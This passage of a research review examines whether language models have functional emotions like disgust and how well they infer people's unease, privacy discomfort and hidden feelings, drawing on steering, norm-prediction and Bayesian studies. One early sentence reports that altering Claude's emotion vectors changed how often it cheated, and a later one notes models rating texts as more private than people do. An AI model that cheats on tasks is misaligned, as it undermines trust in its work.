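Goldenberg and Gross argued in 2026 that emotions involve both interpreting a situation and reorganising how a person processes information, and that models partly do the first and barely do the second. Applied to disgust, this distinction might mean that someone who bites into an apple and finds half a worm interprets the apple as disgusting, but also loses their appetite, inspects the other apples in the bowl and perhaps misses the end of a friend's story. A model that described the apple as disgusting and then helped with an unrelated task exactly as before would have done only the interpreting.

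Claude's fear vectors respond to mentions of dangerous doses of painkiller, which is good evidence that models do some interpreting. The case for functional emotions also rests on experiments that alter such vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues found that this changed what Claude preferred to do and how often it cheated. Tak and colleagues found effects on gambling, blame, generosity and moral condemnation. If adding a single pattern changes behaviour in so many different tasks, the pattern has at least one important property of an emotion.

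A sceptic can reply that these experiments show what happens when someone forces an emotion vector on a model, not that emotions reorganise its processing in ordinary use. For that, the situation itself must activate the vector, and the vector must then affect how the model handles other things. Claude's emotion vectors mostly represented whichever emotion was relevant to the text at hand, and a search for a lasting emotional state found no convincing evidence of one. These findings support Goldenberg and Gross.

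Defenders can reply that a model doesn't need a lasting state if it can look back at the earlier text. If its disgust affected the same decisions in the same way, it would be odd to deny that it was a functional emotion just because the model stored it differently. Shaw and colleagues' results give this view some support, since unpleasant stories affected later, unrelated judgements without any steering. But the effects were clearest in small models, which are also the most easily confused by irrelevant text.

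Part of the disagreement is about how closely a state must resemble a human emotion to be called one, which experiments can't settle. But they could show whether a model's disgust affects its responses in unrelated tasks, and whether its internal representation of disgust causes that effect.

Researchers could test this by having a model read a vivid description of a fridge that has been without power for a month. The description would contain no emotion words, and the model would not be asked about feelings. The model would then do several unrelated tasks, such as judging a case of tax fraud, pricing a mug, planning a dinner and summarising a news report. Researchers would record the activation of the "disgusted" vector throughout and compare the results with those from an equally unpleasant story about a near-miss on a motorway. They would then repeat the experiment with the vector removed.

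If the model had a functional emotion of disgust, the fridge story should affect the tasks differently from the near-miss story. It might make the model less likely to suggest a creamy sauce but have little effect on a recommendation about driving home in the rain. Removing the vector should then reduce those effects. If removing it made no difference, the model would presumably be using the story in some other way, such as reasoning about what someone who had just cleaned the fridge would say. If both stories made the model's answers gloomier in every task, the model would have something closer to a general bad mood than to disgust.

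Researchers would also need to rule out that the model was repeating published findings. The most direct method would be to train a model on text that contained no research on how emotions affect judgement, but this would be expensive and difficult to do thoroughly. It would be cheaper to invent new tasks, test them on people and models at the same time, and compare the results before publishing anything. The model would then have no published results for those tasks to copy, although its answers could still reflect everyday ideas about what disgusted people do.

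Moral condemnation is a poor measure for that comparison, because irrelevant disgust has little or no effect on people's verdicts. Willingness to eat or touch something would be better, because disgust reliably affects both in people. A model that had just read about the fridge could be asked to choose between dishes without any indication that the choice was related to disgust.

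## Can models tell what will make people uneasy?

A system can predict a lot of disgust from information about which things people find revolting. A fridge that has been without power for a month, for example, will disgust almost anyone who opens it, no matter who owns it. To predict unease, the system often also needs information about who is doing what, where and to whom. A hand on the shoulder may be welcome from a friend at a funeral but alarming from a stranger in a lift, and the person who feels uneasy may not be able to say why.

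### Uncertainty about a threat

McAndrew and Koehnke (2016) surveyed 1,341 people online for *On the nature of creepiness*, which they describe as the first empirical study of the subject. They define creepiness as anxiety about whether there is a threat, or what kind of threat it might be. The broadcaster KQED explains that under this definition a killer on the loose is frightening but not creepy, because nobody doubts the danger, and that a socially awkward cousin who is known to be harmless may be strange but isn't creepy either.

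If this is right, unease doesn't simply increase with danger. Suppose a man has been walking behind someone for ten minutes on an empty street. The unease disappears if he turns in at his own front gate, and becomes fear if he pulls out a knife. A model that scored situations only by danger would wrongly pick the knife as the creepiest moment.

*The psychology of who we find creepy and why* (Jarrett, 2016) reports that respondents considered men more likely to be creepy than women, and associated creepiness with unusual nonverbal behaviour and with certain occupations and hobbies. They said a typical creepy person makes them uncomfortable because they can't predict what that person will do. Women were more likely than men to associate creepiness with a sexual threat, so the same conduct may unsettle one person and not another.

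McAndrew and Koehnke conclude that their results are consistent with the idea that creepiness evolved to keep people vigilant while a threat is unclear. However, they surveyed opinions about creepy people and didn't observe anyone becoming uneasy, so some answers may reflect stereotypes. A language model has presumably learned the same stereotypes, so it could reproduce the survey's results and still be wrong about who unsettles people in real life.

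### The uncanny valley

Uncertainty may also explain why some robots and dolls are unsettling. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like objects more as the objects become more humanlike, but that this liking falls sharply when the objects look almost but not quite human, and recovers only when the likeness is nearly perfect. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley, and placed a zombie and a motorised artificial hand at the bottom of it.

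There is good evidence that nearly human things can be unsettling. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and Macdorman, 2022) combined 72 studies and found an effect that *A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* (2024) describes as large. The evidence for the exact shape of Mori's curve is weaker. The 2024 paper cites an experiment by Kätsyri and colleagues that used carefully matched pictures of faces. People's liking for painted faces rose steadily as the faces became more human. For computer-generated faces, the curve flattened but didn't dip.

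Researchers also disagree about what causes the unease. In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) tested the predictions of nine theories and pointed out that artificial animals can produce the feeling too.

Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, turn one explanation into a formula. For each category a thing might belong to, such as robot or human, they calculate how surprising its appearance would be for a member of that category. They then average these surprises, giving more weight to likelier categories. The thing's score is the negative of this average, and a lower score predicts that people will like it less. In an invented example, an ordinary robot is certainly a robot and has a surprise of 1, so its score is −1. A half-human face is equally likely to be a robot or a human, with surprises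 of 6 and 4 respectively, so its score is −(0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4) = −5.

The researchers tested this by showing people images that blended robots with humans. Familiarity ratings dropped for images midway between the two, but dropped less when the images were blurred. People may need a fairly clear view of something that fits no category well to find it uncanny, since an unclear view isn't enough by itself.

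### Information in the wrong place

People can also feel uneasy about what somebody knows. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that each setting has its own norms for gathering and passing on information, and that privacy means respecting them. Her later summary, *Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2013), attributes most concern about privacy to inappropriate flows of information rather than to exposure or loss of control. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* notes that many people wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but would be unhappy if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

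In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draw conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories, such as that someone might be socially isolated. The users then rated their comfort with 215 of these conclusions on a five-point scale. The average was 3.75 if the AI platform used a conclusion to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it and 2.34 if outside apps used it to take actions. The conclusions were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from who would use them and what for.

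Users were also less comfortable with conclusions they found intrusive when those conclusions surprised them. Average comfort was 3.17 for the unsurprising ones and 1.74 for the surprising ones, though these averages come from only 12 and 23 ratings. The difference connects Nissenbaum's theory with McAndrew and Koehnke's, because a user who can't tell how the system reached a conclusion also can't tell what other information it has.

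Critics of Nissenbaum object that people often dispute the norms of a setting, especially where technology is changing quickly. What people are comfortable with can also differ from what is appropriate. *Position* (2025) warns researchers not to treat survey preferences as privacy norms, and gives the example of laws that require doctors to report certain diseases. A patient may hate the idea of such a report even if it is appropriate. Nissenbaum's theory is therefore more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting exactly how someone will feel.

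### Who is asking, and why?

Suppose three people ask someone the same question: "Do you live alone?"

| Who asks | Apparent reason | Expected reaction | A fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor, after an operation | The patient shouldn't be alone overnight | A straightforward answer | The doctor asks again by text that evening, from a personal phone |
| A new colleague, at lunch | Small talk | An answer, perhaps a brief one | The colleague has already offered three unwanted lifts home |
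| A stranger on a night bus | None | Unease, and possibly an invented flatmate | The passenger has just fainted and the stranger is a nurse |

The doctor and the stranger would learn the same fact, but the doctor has a professional reason to ask, and the patient can expect the answer to stay in the medical notes. The stranger on the bus has no obvious reason to ask, and the answer would reveal that nobody is at home waiting for the passenger.

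Both theories predict unease on the bus, but they differ on a fourth case, in which a market researcher asks the question by phone. The researcher has no more right to an answer than the stranger does, but can't follow anyone home. Most people would probably be more annoyed than frightened. An inappropriate question therefore becomes much more unsettling when the person asking might also be a threat.

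The reaction also depends on who is asked. A man travelling with three friends may find the stranger's question merely odd, while a woman travelling alone at one in the morning may be uneasy enough to get off at the next stop.

A model may have learned all of this and still lack the facts needed to answer a question. Someone who types "A person asked if I live alone, is that weird?" has left out almost everything that determines the answer. A sensible reply would be to ask who the person was and where it happened.

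### Predicting what is appropriate

Few researchers have tested models on unease directly, so most of the evidence comes from related judgements, such as what is appropriate or private. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as flirting, crying and belching, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to produce 555 scenarios. A group of 555 Americans each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

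The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating for each scenario five times and averaged its answers. They scored it by mean absolute error, the average gap between its estimates and people's average ratings. For reading in church, for example, GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 and the human average was 6.43, a gap of 3.70. Its average gap over all the scenarios was 0.68. They scored each participant's ratings against the same averages, and GPT-4.5 had a smaller error than all 555. When they rounded its estimates to whole numbers to match the participants' ratings, it still did better than 553 of them.

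Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each beat at least 96% of participants. But the four models tended to make similar mistakes, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.60 between their errors. The table shows how far each model's estimate was above or below people's average.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
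| Mumbling at the cinema | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the cinema | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |

Strimling and colleagues offer some tentative explanations. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but in a cinema it is the most considerate way to talk. People who rated reading in church may have imagined hymns and scripture, while three of the models seem to have interpreted the phrase as being absorbed in a book. Films and novels may show plenty of couples kissing in cinemas but rarely describe the people sitting next to them. The error about kissing is the most relevant to unease, because the models underestimated how much a behaviour bothers bystanders.

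The scenarios vary the behaviour and the place but not the people, so the average rating for "flirting on a bus" doesn't reflect who is flirting with whom, which matters a great deal. Inappropriate behaviour also isn't always unsettling. Belching at a family dinner is rude but not creepy, while a stranger who somehow knows your name is creepy even if perfectly polite.

### One person's discomfort

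GPT-4.5 outperformed all 555 participants, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the participants were giving their own ratings, not trying to guess the average. The researchers argue that the comparison is still fair, since people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they think their society expects. This argument has some merit, but a participant who sees nothing wrong with kissing in a cinema may still know that others do. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest giving people and models the same task.

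The scoring also counts any unusual opinion as an error. Suppose the average rating for sitting next to a stranger on an otherwise empty bus is 5, but one passenger finds it very uncomfortable and rates it 1. That passenger gets an error of 4, while a model that answers 5 gets a perfect score. The model predicted the average more accurately, but the passenger's rating is a better guide to how that passenger feels.

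Research on privacy shows the same difference. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) had 677 people and 13 models rate how private 250 texts were, including emails, medical questions and online confessions. Many of the models agreed strongly with the average human rating, but they agreed with individual people only about as well as people agreed with each other. The models also tended to rate texts as more private than people did, so a system that relied on them might be overcautious.

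*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine models could predict 1,000 individuals' answers to questions about sharing data with AI systems, such as how acceptable it would be for relatives to see what they had told a medical chatbot. The models were given information about each person's experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone would have been right 48.8% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair, because finding the most common answers requires data the models weren't given. Still, it suggests that the information about each person helped the models less than knowing the most common answers would have.

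People's stated attitudes were often a worse guide than their experience with AI, since many who worry about privacy share their data anyway. Past decisions seem to help more. Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, gave models summaries of people's earlier answers and choices about privacy. Accuracy reached 87% on one dataset, and across five datasets it was 6 to 17 percentage points higher than without personal information. The 87% isn't directly comparable with the other study's 40.4%, because the two studies asked different questions.

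### Awkward remarks and strange robots

Models do well on written stories about awkward situations. In the faux pas test, somebody says something tactless without realising it, and the reader has to spot the mistake and explain it. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, now an old model, got nearly full marks in both English and German. But unlike the question about living alone, these stories include the relevant facts, and some of the stories may have been in models' training data.

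Models have more difficulty avoiding unease when nobody has mentioned it. In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), a language model described ways for robots and people to express emotions to each other by touch. Depending on the cultures involved, participants judged 27% to 40% of the robot's touches inappropriate, and 10% to 30% of the human's. They found many of the touches too intimate or unnatural, and were particularly uncomfortable imagining themselves being touched.

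*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of whether models can detect unease. Five models read transcripts of 25 older adults talking to a robot and judged how each person had felt. The models' enjoyment ratings correlated with the participants' own at between 0.46 and 0.72. For comfort, the correlations were between −0.44 and −0.67, so the models tended to give higher comfort ratings to people who had found the conversation stranger. Seven participants had enjoyed the conversation but also found it very strange, and the models judged all seven to be comfortable. The researchers think the models mistook curiosity for comfort.

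This result needs confirming because it rests on one question, whether talking to the robot felt strange. The researchers reversed the scores for that question to measure comfort, and an error in the reversal would also produce negative correlations. They found a similar pattern in artificial conversations, where the models' strangeness ratings ran in the opposite direction to their other ratings. But the models may simply have rated hostile conversations as stranger than happy ones, which would be reasonable.

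A small follow-up avoids the problem by comparing strangeness ratings directly. Four lab members talked to a robot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of them discussed souls and consciousness with it and afterwards rated their conversations 5 out of 5 for strangeness. The model, which had photographs of their faces as well as their words, gave a rating of 1. It did better with a participant who eventually told the robot, "I don't want to talk to you"; the model then raised its rating from 1 to 3. Most people in the larger study who found the conversation strange never said so.

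## How can a reaction be inferred from what a person does and says?

People who feel disgusted or uneasy often keep it to themselves, so others have to infer the feeling from its effects, such as a pushed-away plate, a wrinkled nose or a hasty compliment.

*Affective cognition* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2015) describes the everyday theory of emotion that people seem to rely on. In this theory, a person appraises what happens to them against what they want and expect. The appraisal produces a feeling, which affects their facial expression, words and actions. Other people can see what happened and how the person behaved, but not the feeling.

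Used forwards, the theory gives predictions. A guest who finds a hair in the stew will probably feel disgusted and stop eating. Used backwards, it gives explanations, though less certain ones, because guests stop eating for many reasons. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a piece of behaviour should count:

P(feeling | behaviour) = P(behaviour | feeling) × P(feeling) / P(behaviour)

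The left side is the probability that the person has the feeling, given the behaviour. P(behaviour | feeling), the likelihood, is how probable the behaviour would be if the person had that feeling. P(feeling), the prior, is how probable the feeling was before anyone saw the behaviour. P(behaviour) is how probable the behaviour is overall, whatever the person feels.

Bayes' rule works for any cause and effect. Ong and colleagues give the example of finding a friend in tears. Failing an exam would make her cry, so the likelihood is high. But she no longer takes classes, so the prior probability that she failed an exam is tiny, and another cause is more likely.

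### A guest leaves a stew

Suppose a guest leaves most of a stew, and the host can think of only two explanations, disgust or fullness. Most guests who leave food are full, so the host starts with a probability of 0.2 for disgust and 0.8 for fullness. The table shows how three further clues change these probabilities. All the numbers are invented.

| Clue | Likelihood if disgusted | Likelihood if full | Probability of disgust afterwards |
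|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the plate away | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Wrinkled their nose before tasting | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| "Lovely, I'm just full" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

For the plate, the host multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for disgust and 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 for fullness. Disgust's share of the total is 0.14 / 0.42, or 0.33. Each result becomes the prior for the next clue.

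The strength of a clue depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. A wrinkled nose is a strong clue, even though only half of disgusted guests wrinkle their noses, because a guest who is merely full is ten times less likely to do so. The compliment is almost no evidence because polite guests say it whether they are disgusted or full. It would be stronger evidence from a blunt guest. If this guest would praise a disgusting stew only 20% of the time, the compliment would lower the probability of disgust from 0.83 to 0.53.

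Multiplying the likelihoods in this way assumes that the clues are independent once the feeling is known. Among disgusted guests, for example, those who wrinkled their noses must be no more likely than the others to push the plate away. This assumption is often false. If the guest praises the stew ten times and the host treats each compliment as a new clue, the probability of disgust falls from 0.83 to 0.61. But a guest who is polite once will probably be polite ten times, so the last nine compliments should change the probability very little.

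### Do people follow Bayes' rule?

Ong and colleagues studied how people infer emotions, using a game in which a cartoon character spins a wheel with three possible prizes. In one experiment, 100 people saw where the wheel stopped and rated how strongly the character felt each of eight emotions, including disgust. For most of the emotions, the ratings depended on how much the character had won and how this compared with the wheel's average prize. Falling short of the average affected the ratings more than beating it by the same amount.

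In the next experiment, a grey square hid the result. Another 122 people saw a chart of the character's emotions and judged how likely each prize was. The researchers predicted these judgements by applying Bayes' rule to the first group's ratings, with one adjustable setting for noise. The predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81. The answers from two halves of the group correlated at 0.90, so there was little room for improvement.

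A third experiment showed 465 people the result of the spin, the character's face or both. The researchers combined two clues by multiplying people's judgements from each clue alone and dividing by the prior, which would otherwise count twice. In the stew example, the probability of disgust is 0.33 from the plate alone and 0.71 from the nose alone. Multiplying these and dividing by the prior of 0.2 gives 1.19, while the same steps for fullness give 0.24. Disgust's share of the total is 0.83, as before.

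Predictions that combined the face and the result correlated with people's judgements at 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the face alone and 0.69 for the result alone. The formula gives more weight to the clearer clue, and happy faces were clearer than unhappy ones. An unhappy face could mean any of several things, which makes disgust harder to detect. In the first experiment, disgust and anger had almost the same position on the two main dimensions of the ratings, though a disappointing prize gives people little reason to feel core disgust.

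Later research suggests that people may roughly follow Bayes' rule without weighing every clue as it prescribes. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* reports that people combine faces and situations only to a limited extent, which varies between emotions and between people. *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals* tests a simpler method that gives each clue equal weight, and describes how people combined clues in still frames from videos as "simple but efficient".

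### What does the player want?

Feelings depend on what a person wanted and expected, which an observer usually has to infer too. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, studied this using a British game show. Two players, here called Arthur and Bella, promise each other that they will split a pot of, say, $100,000, then each secretly chooses to split or steal it. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

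The researchers built a computer model of how an observer predicts Arthur's feelings. It isn't a language model, and it works in three steps.

The model first infers Arthur's wants and expectations from his choice. It simulates many players who differ in how much they care about money, about getting less or more than the other player, and about what the audience will think of them, and in how much they trust Bella. Each simulated player usually picks the option that suits them better. The model then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely Arthur is to be each kind of player, given his choice. Suppose half of all players are fair-minded and split 80% of the time, while the rest care only about money and split 30% of the time. If Arthur splits, the probability that he is fair-minded rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

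Once Bella's choice is known, the model calculates Arthur's appraisals. It works out how good the result is for someone with his wants, how it compares with what he expected, and what would have happened if he or Bella had chosen differently. It then converts these appraisals into predicted strengths for 20 emotions, including disgust, using weights learned from the predictions of 554 people.

Houlihan and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of another 1,512 people. They measured agreement with the concordance coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if the predictions are consistently too high or too low. The full model scored 0.854. A version that inferred nothing from Arthur's choice scored 0.762, and one that assumed he cared only about money scored 0.663. Money alone can't explain, for example, why people expected a player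 who shared the pot to be about as joyful as one who stole all of it.

The simulated players also consider what the audience will conclude from their choice. The guest in the soup or stew example similarly chooses words with the host's conclusions in mind, so a polite compliment is poor evidence of the guest's actual reaction.

The researchers point out that a single choice to split or steal is highly ambiguous, so they also tested the effect of knowing something about the player. Each of 20 players came with a photograph and a one-line description, such as a software engineer at Google or a city councilman about to run for higher office. When the engineer and the councilman had both split, people thought the engineer cared more about not being taken advantage of and expected the engineer to feel more envy if the other player stole.

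The model's adjustments matched people's only partly, with a concordance of 0.439, compared with 0.089 and 0.116 for the two simpler versions. Part of the shortfall arose because people disagreed with one another about how to adjust for each player.

All these scores measure agreement with observers. The games were invented, so nobody could check what Arthur really felt.

### Can language models reason in both directions?

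In 2023, Houlihan and colleagues doubted that language models had the logical and causal reasoning that people develop in childhood. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on the same kind of inference.

In one of their stories, a student called Amy applies to two colleges. Each version has four parts: the outcome, two appraisals (such as whether she got what she wanted and whether she felt in control) and her emotion. Each question leaves out one part, which has to be inferred from the other three. For example, if Amy was rejected by the local college, thought she could influence the decision and feels joyful, she presumably wanted to go to the other college. The researchers wrote 1,280 questions, half of them with a picture of the character's face, and collected answers from 567 people.

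The table shows how often people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the most common human answer to questions without faces. Guessing would score 25% for emotions and 50% for everything else.

| What to infer | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, in stories about goals and control | 64% | 62% |
| Outcome, in stories about goals and control | 92% | 87% |
| Whether the character felt in control | 73% | 87% |
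| Outcome, in stories about safety and expectation | 76% | 89% |
| Whether the character felt safe | 70% | 61% |

Claude scored far below the human figure only on safety, the appraisal most closely related to unease. A system could score higher than the human figures, since one that always picked the most common answer would score 100%.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with people by 6.9 percentage points on average. For GPT-4, agreement about whether the outcome matched the character's goal rose from 71% to 89%. But more evidence sometimes lowered scores. When Claude also saw the character's face, its score for inferring outcomes in the stories about goals and control fell from 87% to 73%. A system that combined clues well could have ignored a face that didn't help.

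These models are now old, and the stories were easier than real life because they stated what Amy wanted or whether she felt in control, which an observer usually has to guess. Later researchers have tested newer models on harder versions.

In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) turned the game show into 432 short texts, some recast as a business deal or a romantic commitment. Four models had to choose which of six emotions a character would feel. Gemma 7B got 57.9% right, o3-mini 55.6%, Mistral 7B 54.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 52.0%. Guessing would get about 17% right.

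These scores are hard to interpret because the answers counted as correct came from appraisal theory. Gandhi and colleagues also took their answers from theory at first, but people agreed with those answers only 41% of the time when inferring emotions in the stories about safety and expectation. People agreed with each other 69% of the time. A model that disagrees with the theory may therefore still be right about people.

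Some models, especially Gemma, erred by predicting strong anger whenever a text said that the character found the result unfair, however the game had turned out. They seem to have learned that unfairness goes with anger and given the rest of the situation too little weight. Who was responsible also had little effect on the models' answers.

Yeo and Jaidka then reversed the task by giving the models a character's emotion and asking what had happened. The models usually explained anger, disappointment and regret by saying that the character had split and the other player had stolen. They rarely suggested that both had stolen, though the character would have left with nothing in either case. This is reasonable for anger, since betrayal is the likelier cause and a good reasoner limited to one answer will give the likeliest. But it looks like a mistake for regret, because Houlihan's observers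 expected more regret from a player who had stolen and won nothing than from one who had split and been betrayed.

The only one of the four models designed to reason at length, o3-mini, did no better than Gemma. This seems to conflict with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning helped, but theirs is the better test because they compared the same model with and without reasoning. In contrast, o3-mini is a small model optimised for mathematics and science, and it differs from Gemma in many other ways.

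None of this shows whether a language model's forward and backward judgements fit together as Bayes' rule requires. Researchers could test this by repeating the wheel experiments with a model. In separate conversations, they would ask how likely a disgusted guest and a full guest are to push a plate away, how common each kind of guest is, and how likely a guest who pushed the plate away is to be disgusted. If the last answer didn't follow from the others, the model would probably be relying on separate associations for each question.

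### Changing an appraisal inside a model

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) looked for the appraisal step in models' activations. They used 6,800 short descriptions of real events, whose writers had named their own emotions, including disgust, and rated their appraisals.

The researchers tested ten models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers to identify the emotion from the activations at each layer. Accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, accuracy peaked at about layer 10.

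The researchers then copied activations from the model's processing of one description into its processing of another, to test whether the model would name the first description's emotion. Copying the output of the attention heads worked mainly in the middle layers. When the task was instead to name the first word of a text, the final layers mattered most. The middle layers therefore seem to matter for working out the emotion in particular, not just for answering any question in this format.

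To study appraisals, the researchers found directions in the activations that tracked the writers' ratings, such as how pleasant the event was and how responsible someone else was for it. These directions overlapped because unpleasant events are often somebody's fault, so the researchers removed from each direction what it shared with the others. They then added or subtracted a direction at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B.

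The emotions the model inferred changed much as appraisal theory predicts. Increasing another person's responsibility made the model answer "anger" more often, and decreasing that responsibility made it answer "guilt" more often. Increasing pleasantness led to more joy and pride, while decreasing it led to more sadness, guilt and anger. The same changes gave implausible results when made in the early layers and had no effect when made in the late ones.

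This is the closest anyone has come to showing that a language model works out an appraisal and then uses it to infer a feeling, but the evidence doesn't establish that order. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals in the model may only accompany emotions or result from them. They also separated the appraisal directions from one another but not from the emotion directions. In the early and middle layers, the direction for another person's responsibility resembles the one for anger, so adding it may have pushed the model toward "anger" directly.

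The experiment on appraisals also tested only one model, a very small one. For all ten models, the researchers analysed only the descriptions for which the model had correctly named the writer's emotion, and accuracy was as low as about 40%. The results may therefore explain how models reach correct answers, but not why they are often wrong.

### Mixed feelings and hidden ones

The guest in the stew example can easily be both disgusted and full, although the example treats these as alternatives. The guest may also be touched that the host went to so much trouble, and a little ashamed of leaving the food. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 people's accounts of recent events and let them choose as many emotions as they liked. Of these, 456 reported positive emotions and 771 reported negative ones, so at least 227 must have reported both. A system that has to choose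 one emotion would describe those people incompletely.

Sun and colleagues also asked people to explain their appraisals in their own words. For 500 of the accounts, five other people read the story and tried to infer the writer's appraisals and emotions. The researchers gave the same tasks to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models matched or beat the human readers on some tasks but were weaker at explaining the appraisals. All six models had trouble identifying positive emotions.

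The most revealing test kept the story the same and changed only the explanation. If a guest wrote that leaving the stew was entirely their own choice, but a reader thought the guest had been powerless, the researchers would replace the guest's explanation with the reader's. They would then check whether the model's predicted emotions changed in the same way as the emotion ratings differed between the two people. The models that predicted emotions best were not always the most sensitive to these changes. Some of them may infer the usual emotion almost directly from the kind of event, which fails when someone sees the event in an unusual way.

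People also hide what they feel. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* discusses a friend who has lost a job but is smiling. An observer might judge by the face and conclude that the friend is happy, or judge by the situation and conclude the opposite. Another possibility is that the friend is sad but smiling because other people are watching.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine language models on questions written by experts in Chinese and English. All nine did worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones in both languages. The table shows results for three of them.

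| Model | Apparent, Chinese | Hidden, Chinese | Apparent, English | Hidden, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 58% | 60% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 57% | 60% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 48% | 57% | 33% |

In one question, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it. The colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the colleague felt aggrieved, but the correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues found that models repeatedly misclassified restrained resistance as passive hurt. The models would presumably make a similar mistake with a guest who coldly calls the stew "certainly unusual", inferring that the guest felt hurt.

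The low English scores may partly reflect the questions. A reply that is clearly frosty in a Chinese office can sound like an ordinary request in English, but the answer counted as correct is still the one the experts had in mind. The gap in Chinese is harder to explain this way. The models may still represent hidden feelings, since Sofroniew and colleagues found vectors in a later Claude model that respond when a speaker conceals an emotion.

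Several models also combined clues badly when judging whether someone was in crisis. One user complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. The models rated the risk as elevated because of isolated negative phrases and seemed to ignore the holiday.

### When the evidence fits more than one feeling

Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, but no model can use a behaviour to distinguish between two feelings if the behaviour is equally likely under both. The likelihoods cancel out, so the observer's relative belief in the two feelings stays the same as it was beforehand.

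Even when the evidence is strong, people who see the same behaviour and reason correctly can reach very different conclusions if their priors differ. In the stew example, a host who starts with a 0.2 probability of disgust ends at 0.82 after seeing all three clues. A host who starts at 0.02, because this guest has happily eaten the same stew many times, ends at 0.27. One who starts at 0.5, because the guest is known to be squeamish about meat, ends at 0.95.

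The explanations an observer considers matter as much as the probabilities assigned to them. The host considered only disgust and fullness, so their probabilities had to add up to 1. If the guest felt ish or had just remembered an allergy, the calculation would still have produced a confident answer. More clues wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake, since a sick guest may also wrinkle their nose and push the plate away.

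A language model's priors presumably come from what people have written about one another, which includes stereotypes. The people in Houlihan's study also relied on stereotypes when they judged from a job title that an engineer would be more envious than a councilman. A stereotype can improve guesses on average and still mislead an observer about a particular engineer.

Models may also assign likelihoods that are too extreme. *Too Categorical to be Human* found that models' appraisals separate emotions more sharply than people's do. If the same is true of behaviour, a model might estimate that 95% of disgusted guests push their plates away but only 10% of full guests do. Seeing a guest push the plate away would then, on its own, raise the model's probability of disgust from 0.2 to 0.70, instead of to 0.33.

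Unlike someone who can only watch, the host can look for a clue that separates the explanations, for example by offering pudding. If 90% of guests disgusted by the stew would accept it, but only 30% of full ones would, a yes raises the probability of disgust from 0.82 to 0.93. A chatbot that hears about the dinner afterwards can ask whether the guest had pudding.

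## How well do models read one person, and people from other cultures?

In most tests of emotion recognition, researchers ask outside readers, rather than the writer, what the writer of a text felt. They mark a model as correct when it agrees with those readers.

### Whose answer counts as correct?

Suppose the guest texts a friend, "Well, that was a memorable stew." The guest was revolted, but three outside readers think the guest was amused. A model scored against the readers' labels gets full marks for answering "amused" and none for "disgusted."

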